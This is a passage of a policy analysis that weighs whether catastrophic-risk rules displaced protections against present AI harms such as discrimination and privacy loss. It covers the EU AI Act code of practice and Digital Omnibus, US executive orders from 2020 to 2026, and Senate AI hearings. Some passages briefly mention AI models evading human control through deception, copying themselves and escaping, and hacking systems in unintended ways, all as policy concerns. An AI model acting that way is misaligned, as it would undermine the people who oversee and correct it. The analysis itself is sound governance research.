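The drafters took that condition from the Act. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the supply chain.

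The drafters read strictly the opening condition that a risk be specific to frontier capabilities. If a small model from three years ago produces the same sexist stereotypes as a new frontier model, the stereotypes don't meet the condition, however many people see them. Help with making a nerve agent clearly meets it if only the newest models can give that help.

Several of the Act's negotiators, including Parliament's lead negotiators and a representative of the Spanish presidency, rejected this reading in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. The letter became public on 25 March 2025. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from digital-rights groups, children's charities and researchers, reports the negotiators' view that wide reach or foreseeable harm makes a risk significant enough. It adds that Article 51 lets the Commission classify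 a model as posing systemic risk for its impact as well as its capabilities.

Both camps cite the Act, but the critics rely heavily on Recital 110, a passage in its preamble that includes harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among its examples of systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera and two colleagues trace the recital almost entirely to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7's code for developers of advanced AI, which also names these harms. One of them, Caroli, helped write the Act. CDT adds that Chapter V requires developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd to make a company report such a breach but not look for the risk beforehand.

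The drafters' reading fits the grammar of Article 3(65) better. The word "or" separates two ways of having a significant impact, and in both cases the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 51 determines which models fall under the upper level of duties, not which risks their developers must assess. The negotiators' letter shows what some lawmakers intended, but they wrote it nine months after the Act's adoption.

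The recital is better evidence, because lawmakers adopted it with the articles. A recital cannot override an article, but it can show how to read one, and it would be strange for lawmakers to give discrimination as an example of something their definition excludes. Some discrimination also meets the definition under the strict reading. CDT cites research in which larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. A bias that grows with a model's size is at least partly related to capability. The strict reading is therefore a poor reason to make the whole category optional, though it is fair to ask which forms of discrimination are systemic.

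The definition also cannot explain the timing. Article 3(65) was the same in December 2024, when the drafters put specificity to high-impact capabilities first among their criteria but still kept discrimination on the compulsory list.

### What the final code restored

The final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reversed part of the change. Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In a step that is no longer optional, a developer must list possible systemic risks of all five types, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

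Next the developer decides which of the listed risks are systemic. Appendix 1.2 sets three essential conditions, taken from Article 3(65), and one is still that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The four compulsory risks of the third draft, now in Appendix 1.4, are not subject to this test, because every signatory has to treat them as systemic.

A company might find that its new frontier model marks down job applications from women with gaps in employment. The first two drafts would have required it to assess large-scale discrimination whatever the origin of the bias. The third would have allowed it to skip the subject. The final code requires it to list discrimination as a possible risk and examine it, but if its older and weaker models show the same bias, it may conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and end its assessment there. It must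 explain how it reached that conclusion in the report it sends to the AI Office before release, so the office can at least challenge it.

If the company decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, nearly the whole procedure applies. The company must test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and delay release until the risk is acceptable. The remaining difference is that the four compulsory risks always need measurable tiers, while the company may use other criteria for discrimination if tiers are unsuitable.

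ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, both describe the code as having four fixed risks and a wider duty to identify others. The final code is clearly better for fundamental rights than the third draft. It is weaker on discrimination than the first two drafts, because the developer can now decide that the subject needs no further work, but it is at least as strong on privacy as the second draft. All versions go further than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no duties for general-purpose models.

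### Why the drafters narrowed the list

In *EU AI Act*, its late 2024 comments on the first draft of the code, Hugging Face predicted that if developers spent heavily on the draft's chosen categories, risks with better recent evidence behind them would probably get too few resources. The company hosts open AI models and has a commercial interest in light duties for them. Its prediction was about where developers would put their effort, so the later removal of discrimination from the compulsory list does not confirm it.

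The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious, but wrote that they had removed discrimination from that list because other laws dealt with such risks better. They cited the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the EU's data-protection law, and its two laws on large digital platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT found gaps in all of these. A product built on a frontier model may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. Even when it does, the firm that builds it can do little about bias in a model it bought from someone else. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment. How data-protection law applies to a trained model was still under discussion, case by case.

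The chairs also wanted to make compliance easy. In an explanation published with the third draft and quoted in the joint letter, they sought to build on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". All but one of the company frameworks they cited did little or nothing about human rights, and those of Meta and Google omitted bias. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, a participant at a workshop in March 2025 spoke of the need to reduce requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

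These statements support a limited version of the crowding-out claim. Companies had written their frameworks around catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so discrimination was left out when the chairs used those frameworks as a model. But the chairs chose that model to spare companies work, and if the frameworks had already included bias testing, the same motive would have favoured keeping discrimination on the list.

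Some facts count against the stronger claim that catastrophic risks displaced discrimination. Both had been on the compulsory list for two drafts, and no new frontier risk replaced discrimination when the third draft removed it in March. The third draft was also weaker in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the draft's safeguards were considerably diluted from the first draft, and the chairs dropped the performance indicators that the second draft had attached to its commitments, including those on catastrophic risk. Bengio's involvement proves little either way, because he also led the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual images as established harms of general-purpose AI.

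### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed its changes to the Act on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the first formal amendment of the AI Act. The European Parliament voted for the text on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

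| Subject | Date under the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |
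| Compliance of models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | No change |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the most consequential change. The delay is 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III. A company selling software that ranks job applicants will have to manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias and provide for human oversight from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Equality and data-protection law still protect applicants, but usually only after somebody suspects discrimination, whereas the high-risk rules would have required the seller to look for it in advance.

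Some present-harm provisions grew. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the law adds two prohibitions to Article 5, bringing the total to ten. MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026) notes that they concern non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. They cover "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's largest fines. Lawmakers thus treated this harm far more severely than the code did, whose drafters had left it as an open question in November 2024 and an optional one the following March.

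The Omnibus also gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should help against discrimination, with some loss of privacy. It does not make up for the delay, because allowing companies to look for bias is much weaker than requiring them to.

### Standards, competitiveness or catastrophe

Supporters of the postponement mainly cited missing standards and competitiveness. The standards were indeed missing. Caroli wrote in November 2024 that none yet existed for high-risk systems and that the European standards bodies aimed to finish them by April 2025, in time for companies to prepare. The bodies missed that target. A company can comply without a standard, but it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate" human oversight requires, and a small company may be unable to afford advice.

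The Commission's proposal tied the delay to the missing standards. The duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers kept only the fixed dates. That gives companies certainty, but the duties will not begin until December 2027 even if good standards arrive a year earlier, and missing standards would not justify that extra wait.

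Competitiveness helps explain the rest. Lewis Silkin describes the aim as simplifying the rules, reducing the regulatory burden and solving implementation problems. White & Case lists eased requirements for certain categories of business. Missing standards alone would hardly explain that easing. The wish to reduce the burden on business had already shaped the Council's exemptions in 2022, before the alarm over extinction, and the third draft of the code in 2025.

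Lawmakers postponed the rules on hiring and credit but left those on frontier models alone. This is strong evidence that catastrophic-risk provisions crowded out present-harm ones, but the timetable offers a simpler explanation. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the duties on general-purpose models had been in force for more than three months and their code of practice was ready. Delaying them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following. Lawmakers could still have postponed the Commission's enforcement powers but chose not to, so the frontier-risk rules did have enough support to keep their dates.

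The Omnibus added no new duty on catastrophic risk to replace the high-risk rules it delayed. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators missed their late April 2026 target for a final deal because they disagreed about Annex I, the list of products that fall under existing EU safety law. That dispute was not about catastrophic risk. The delay also doesn't look like a trade for catastrophic-risk provisions. If some negotiators accepted it in return for the ban on nudification apps, that ban also addresses a present harm.

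Work on the code may have indirectly slowed the high-risk rules by taking up staff time, since the Commission was helping to prepare both the code and the guidance on high-risk systems. But the standards came from separate bodies with their own experts, and there is no sign that work on the code held them up. The choice of procedures in 2024 matters more. Lawmakers gave Chapter V a quick procedure because it was due to apply within a year, and left high-risk systems to a slow one that then ran late.

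### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, gain access to the models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers and clarified its supervisory role. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the two new bans since 2 December 2026.

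The delay of the high-risk rules leaves a large gap and makes the code's weakness on discrimination more serious. When the drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list, they relied partly on the Act's rules for AI systems to deal with it. Those rules will not cover hiring, credit or education until December 2027. Until then, a frontier developer may decide that its model's bias is not a systemic risk, and a company that builds the model into hiring software has no duty under the high-risk rules to correct it.

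## Biden's 2023 executive order and the Trump orders that replaced it

US presidents have made much of federal AI policy by executive order. Such an order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 covered discrimination, jobs, privacy and catastrophic risk. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration has since removed most of the language on equity, but government experts still test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Anyone who compared only the texts of 2023 and 2026 would suspect that catastrophic-risk provisions had crowded out those on present harms.

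### Federal policy before 2023

The baseline includes Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, during his first term, to cover the use of AI by federal agencies outside defence and intelligence. It set nine principles, including accuracy, regular monitoring and respect for privacy and civil rights, and required agencies to publish lists of the AI they used. The order was binding on agencies but vague. For example, it did not specify what a benefits office should test before letting software flag claims as fraudulent.

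The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was much more specific but had no legal force. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Under the last two, a person whose loan application is rejected by a computer should be told why and be able to take the matter to a human. Neither document contained a frontier-risk provision.

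### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In *By the Numbers* (2023), Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 150 separate requirements in the order. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, says only "over 100", so the total depends on how one divides the tasks.

Section 4 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on safety and security, contained the frontier-risk provisions. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered highly capable models that could help non-experts make weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Companies had to describe the training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests.

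Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later chose. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10^20 operations a second, also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

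Biden could impose these duties because the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. But companies only had to report, so a company could still release a model that did badly in the company's own safety tests.

Section 4 also dealt with some present harms by calling for a report on labelling synthetic content and on ways to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Most of the other present-harm provisions were in sections 6 to 9. The deadline figures below come from Stanford HAI.

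| Section | Typical requirement | Whom it bound | Share of requirements with a fixed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: Safety and security | Reports on very large training runs | AI developers, as well as agencies | 90% |
| 6: Workers | Best practices for employers that use AI | The Labor Department; employers could ignore the advice | 50% |
| 7: Civil rights | Guidance on fair hiring for federal contractors | The Labor Department; contractors stayed under existing law | 64% |
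| 8: Consumers, patients, passengers and students | A task force and a plan for AI in health care | The health department | Not given |
| 9: Privacy | A review of the personal data that agencies buy | The White House budget office | 50% |

The frontier-risk provisions clearly had more force than the present-harm ones. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government, and the reporting rules in section 4 were the main exception. The order only encouraged independent regulators to act. For instance, it invited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias. Deadlines also matter, because Stanford HAI found in earlier research on AI orders that agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably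 higher rate than tasks without them.

Legal authority explains much of this gap. Biden had a statute that let him demand information from companies for national defence, but none that let him order every private employer to audit its hiring software. Civil-rights law already applied to employers and lenders that used AI, so guidance could help agencies enforce it. No earlier law required a company to tell the government that it was training a very large model.

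The subjects differ less in their number of requirements than in force. Stanford HAI found 23 requirements in section 4, or 15% of the total, on safety testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons. Another 21 concerned hiring AI specialists into government. Civil rights and equity was one of the two largest categories in its chart of individual subjects. Compared with the baseline of 2020 and 2022, Biden's order added frontier-risk provisions while also expanding present-harm provisions.

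### The budget office's 2024 memo

The best evidence of that growth is M-24-10, a memo on agencies' own use of AI that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024. Section 10 had required the office to set minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety, and it listed the Blueprint as a source for them. The memo turned much of the Blueprint's advice into requirements for agencies.

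The memo distinguished "safety-impacting" uses, such as controlling a dam, from "rights-impacting" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit. An agency that used AI software to pick out disability claims for investigation, for example, had to assess the likely effects, test the software in realistic conditions, obtain an independent evaluation and keep monitoring the results. Because the software affected claimants' rights, the agency also had to look for and reduce discrimination, consult affected groups and tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. It had to offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out.

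Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or their chief AI officer granted a waiver. A second memo, M-24-18, took a similar approach to the AI that agencies buy. Both memos went well beyond the 2020 order, but neither protected tenants from private landlords' screening software.

To address frontier risks, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reporting duty permanent and required developers to report every quarter. The rule was still a draft when Biden left office in January 2025. By then, the deadline for agencies to comply with the rules on rights had already passed.

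### The repeal and the second budget memo

CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a reprint of the federal code with its notes, records that Trump revoked Biden's order through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. It was the 59th of 78 Biden orders and memorandums that Trump revoked there. The revocation ended both the reporting duty for frontier developers and the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

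Reports and guidance that agencies had already finished did not disappear automatically. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and prepare an action plan, and gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memos (Federal Register, 2025).

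The office replaced the main memo in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new memo still requires agencies to test sensitive systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, offer human review or an appeal, and stop using any system that does not comply. The impact assessment still has to consider privacy and civil rights. But the new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and dropped the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. It also set a new deadline of April 2026, which gave agencies that had not finished their checks under Biden up to 16 more months.

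So much survived partly because Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 that required the Office of Management and Budget to issue this kind of guidance. The new memo is weaker on discrimination than the 2024 memo, but it is still stronger than the 2020 order, which Trump left in force. That order told agencies to be able to switch off AI that performed badly, but it did not spell out the tests and impact assessments that the new memo requires.

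### The Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to a later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). One was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published that voluntary guide in January 2023.

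This deletion is the best known of the period, but it has little direct effect on the public. Companies were always free to ignore the framework, and its main passage on diversity is about who works on managing AI risk. The plan did not list the framework's separate passages on harmful bias for removal. The loss of the budget memo's discrimination checks matters more because agencies had to carry them out.

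The plan kept some present-harm items in a different form. It called for research on AI's effects on jobs, retraining for displaced workers and better ways for courts to detect deepfake evidence. It had more on national security, where it called for government experts to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks and backed the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also kept loss of control on the agenda by supporting research on how to understand and control advanced systems, but it placed no duty on developers to address that risk.

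On the same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order treats it as a defect when a model changes the race or sex of historical figures to make its pictures more diverse. The rule applies only to companies that sell to the government, and its terms go into their contracts.

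This is a present-harm provision only if one counts slanted output as a harm, as the administration does. It does not protect a job applicant whom software unfairly rejects. The administration replaced the earlier rules on bias with rules based on a nearly opposite idea of bias, not with frontier-risk provisions.

### From Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their new models before release. The institute worked mainly on severe risks from frontier models, but it also published guidance on synthetic content, including sexual images.

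In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its remit to risks that officials consider demonstrable, above all cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Britain had also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that February.

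The tests continued. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The firm traces the process to the Biden administration. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note from the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

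| Subject | Late 2024, under Biden | December 2026, under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on very large training runs | Compulsory | Revoked without a federal replacement |
| Government tests of frontier models before release | Voluntary | Voluntary, with an added framework for cyber capabilities |
| Testing and impact assessment of agencies' sensitive uses | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Separate checks for discrimination in those uses | Compulsory | Dropped |
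| Opt-out from AI decisions by agencies | Compulsory where practicable | Dropped |
| Human review or appeal | Compulsory | Compulsory where appropriate |
| Jobs | Studies and voluntary guidance for employers | Studies and retraining |
| Bias in language models that agencies buy | Checks for discrimination | Contract terms on ideological neutrality |

### Why the equity rules went

The table offers some support for the critics' view. Tests for weapons and cyber risks survived the change of president, evidently because they concerned national security, while checks for discrimination did not. But this is crowding out only if the tests contributed to the loss of the equity rules, and three facts are strong evidence against that.

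Trump revoked the reporting duty, the strongest frontier-risk provision in Biden's order, in the same sentence as the civil-rights section. An administration making room for catastrophic risk would have been unlikely to revoke that duty. A few weeks later, in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told world leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

The stated reasons also fit a change of political aims, and they match what the administration did outside AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order because, in the party's view, it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". It lists the order on woke AI and a December 2025 order against state AI laws among the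 president's achievements.

The third fact comes from orders that never mentioned frontier models. The list that revoked Executive Order 14110 also revoked Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity, which had told agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop relying, as far as possible, on disparate-impact liability, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately, even when nobody intended it. This principle is among the most useful tools against biased software, because intent can rarely be proved in such cases. Trump therefore removed equity rules where no frontier-risk provision was present, so something other than frontier risk was enough to remove them.

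Concern about catastrophe might also have contributed indirectly to the loss of the civil-rights section. Parts of the technology industry opposed the reporting duty, and putting it in the same order as the civil-rights section could have made the whole order more likely to be revoked. But the revocation of the February 2023 order suggests that the civil-rights section would have been revoked anyway.

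The other route is the competition between countries that Nature's 2023 editorial warned about. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's page on the plan, opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", but the prize it describes is economic and military advantage. The same reasoning led the administration to oppose duties on frontier developers. Its drive for deregulation and its hostility to diversity policies are enough to explain the deletions, without fears of extinction.

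### The 2026 orders on frontier models

Frontier-risk provisions grew again in June 2026, more than 16 months after the repeal. The new order, Executive Order 14409, is much narrower than Biden's and deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, though Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, presents it as a sharp change of course.

Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licence or permit.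 Both the classification and the access depend on voluntary cooperation, whereas Biden's order required developers to report and defined the models of concern by weapons and loss of control as well as cyber capabilities.

Industry pressure seems to have weakened this order too. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked parts of it. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. Industry lobbying can therefore weaken rules on frontier models as well as rules on hiring software.

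The order does include some present-harm provisions, but nothing on discrimination, privacy or work. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws that also cover identity fraud and wire fraud. It also seeks to give defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which criminals already attack.

Officials finished the testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that they had not published it by 10 September, so outsiders could not check which capabilities the tests covered or what happened to a model that did badly.

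On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a two-page accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord is broader than the June order, but it creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

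He also signed an order that day telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term keeps the existing legal definition, so it changes nobody's duties. The change will matter to anyone who searches later federal documents for the old term.

None of these measures can have caused the deletions of January and April 2025, which came first. They could still draw money away from work on present harms. The June order directed the budget office to look for federal grant programmes with "available and relevant funding" that could go to developers of AI tools for finding software flaws. The order names no programme that would lose money, and better defences would also protect hospitals and banks from the kinds of attacks they already face.

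## Testimony in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Congress has passed few laws on AI, but its committees have held many hearings on it. The transcripts show who raised which harms and how others responded.

Catastrophic risks could crowd out present harms at a hearing because each senator's time is limited. Lawmakers can add a section on weapons to a bill without removing one on hiring, but a senator who spends seven minutes on engineered viruses has no time left to ask about telephone scams. In May 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, told Senator John Kennedy that safety research has a short-term and a long-term side and that "we need to look at both". Kennedy cut him off to leave time for another witness.

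The limit matters less for Congress as a whole, because several committees can work at once. Senator Alex Padilla went back and forth between that same hearing and another committee's session on AI in government. Speaking time is also a poor measure of results. Members can discuss a harm for hours without voting on it, and nobody records the questions they chose not to ask. Testimony can therefore show whether catastrophic risk came to dominate the discussion, but not whether anyone lost a legal protection as a result.

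### Six hearings on the oversight of AI

The most systematic study of this testimony is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). It covers about 15 hours of recorded testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages, most of them about three lines long, into themes to identify recurring ideas about AI.

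Leach found that witnesses promised enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer, and that senators repeated the promises with fewer caveats. Both groups treated the spread of AI as inevitable. An executive of the chip company NVIDIA and Senator Cory Booker each said that the genie was out of the bottle. Witnesses and senators also described AI as a contest between American and Chinese values, which made strict regulation look foreign. Leach argues that this talk sidelined current harms, including scams against older people and environmental damage that falls disproportionately on Black communities.

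She agrees with the critics that present harms got too little attention, but fear of catastrophe is not among the three themes she blames. The belief that AI is inevitable also worked against a frontier-risk proposal. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, mentioned experts' calls to pause AI development but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach did not measure how much time each harm received, so "sidelined" is her judgement of the discussion as a whole. Her figures also don't clearly support her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She counts 21 witnesses in one place, but elsewhere writes that ten of sixteen were industry representatives. Her appendix names 21 and labels eight of them as technology industry. Another five, including academics such as Yoshua Bengio, have some present or past tie to it. The industry's share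 is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how many of those five are counted. None of the 21 represented a trade union.

The hearing titles do not suggest that catastrophe dominated. Two hearings were entirely about present harms, namely election deepfakes and damage to journalism. The other four had general titles, such as "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", and none was about catastrophe alone.

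### May 2023: a question about extinction becomes one about jobs

The first of the six hearings was on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The witnesses were Marcus, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms that had already occurred, including housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. He said that perhaps "the biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

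According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal then quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered with his views on employment. Marcus said that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not said what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

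Of the first ten senators to ask questions, only Kennedy focused his questions on the possibility of AI being used to kill everyone. The others asked mostly about jobs, elections, musicians' rights, local newspapers, legal liability and the quality of AI in languages other than English. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a summary from the office of Sen. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, highlights election integrity and company liability.

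The witnesses disagreed about priorities. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models and test whether they could copy themselves and escape. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were not for "what these models are capable of today". Montgomery instead wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, with bias tests for the riskier uses. She argued that Congress should not "slow down regulation to address real risks right now" by waiting for a new agency.

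She was predicting crowding out, and two senators rejected her warning for different reasons. Lindsey Graham said he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for such a transformative technology. Chris Coons answered that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Coons added that Congress had failed to pass a privacy law even though industry had asked for one. Congress had already been failing to do so for years, so the new alarm about AI was not the cause.

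### July 2023: witnesses on catastrophe, questions on elections

The hearing of 25 July 2023 is a harder test, because all three witnesses had signed the extinction statement. They were Bengio, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell.

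The witnesses had limited time for their opening statements and spent more of it on catastrophic risks than on present harms. Amodei's written testimony covered bias, privacy and misinformation, then misuse of more capable systems, and finally the possibility that autonomous models could threaten humanity. When he spoke, he focused on misuse and warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Russell listed bias, disinformation, manipulation and effects on employment, and offered to discuss any of them, but spent most of his statement on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio mentioned discrimination once before turning to loss of control.

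The senators then moved much of the discussion to other subjects. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake videos of candidates and about callers who clone a granddaughter's voice to get money. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and songwriters' incomes. Hawley asked who owned the AI companies and what would happen to chip supplies if China invaded Taiwan. He also cited a report that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT.

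Blumenthal returned to catastrophic risk in the second round, asking about AI that could develop a pandemic virus on its own and about "safety brakes" for systems that spread like a computer virus. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, found "a surprising amount" of discussion of existential risk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's full July transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), supports this, but it also contains long exchanges on elections, privacy and labour that a collection of passages on extinction would omit.

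The senators' press releases have a different emphasis. Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, puts election security first. Sen. Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names the role of large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. Senators' offices write press releases for voters, so they are better evidence of what the senators wanted to be known for than of how the hearing time was spent.

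Senators could raise any harm they liked, but the choice of witnesses still limited the answers they got on some of them. When Blackburn asked how musicians could keep earning a living, Russell said he was not really a copyright expert and recommended a colleague for a future hearing. When Klobuchar asked about voice-cloning scams, Amodei noted that they were already illegal, supported stronger protections and left the details to Congress. A consumer lawyer or a fraud investigator in one of the three seats could have said which rules would help. Other sessions partly filled the gap. The same subcommittee later heard from news organisations and deepfake-detection companies, and Coons had announced hearings on patents and copyright for that summer.

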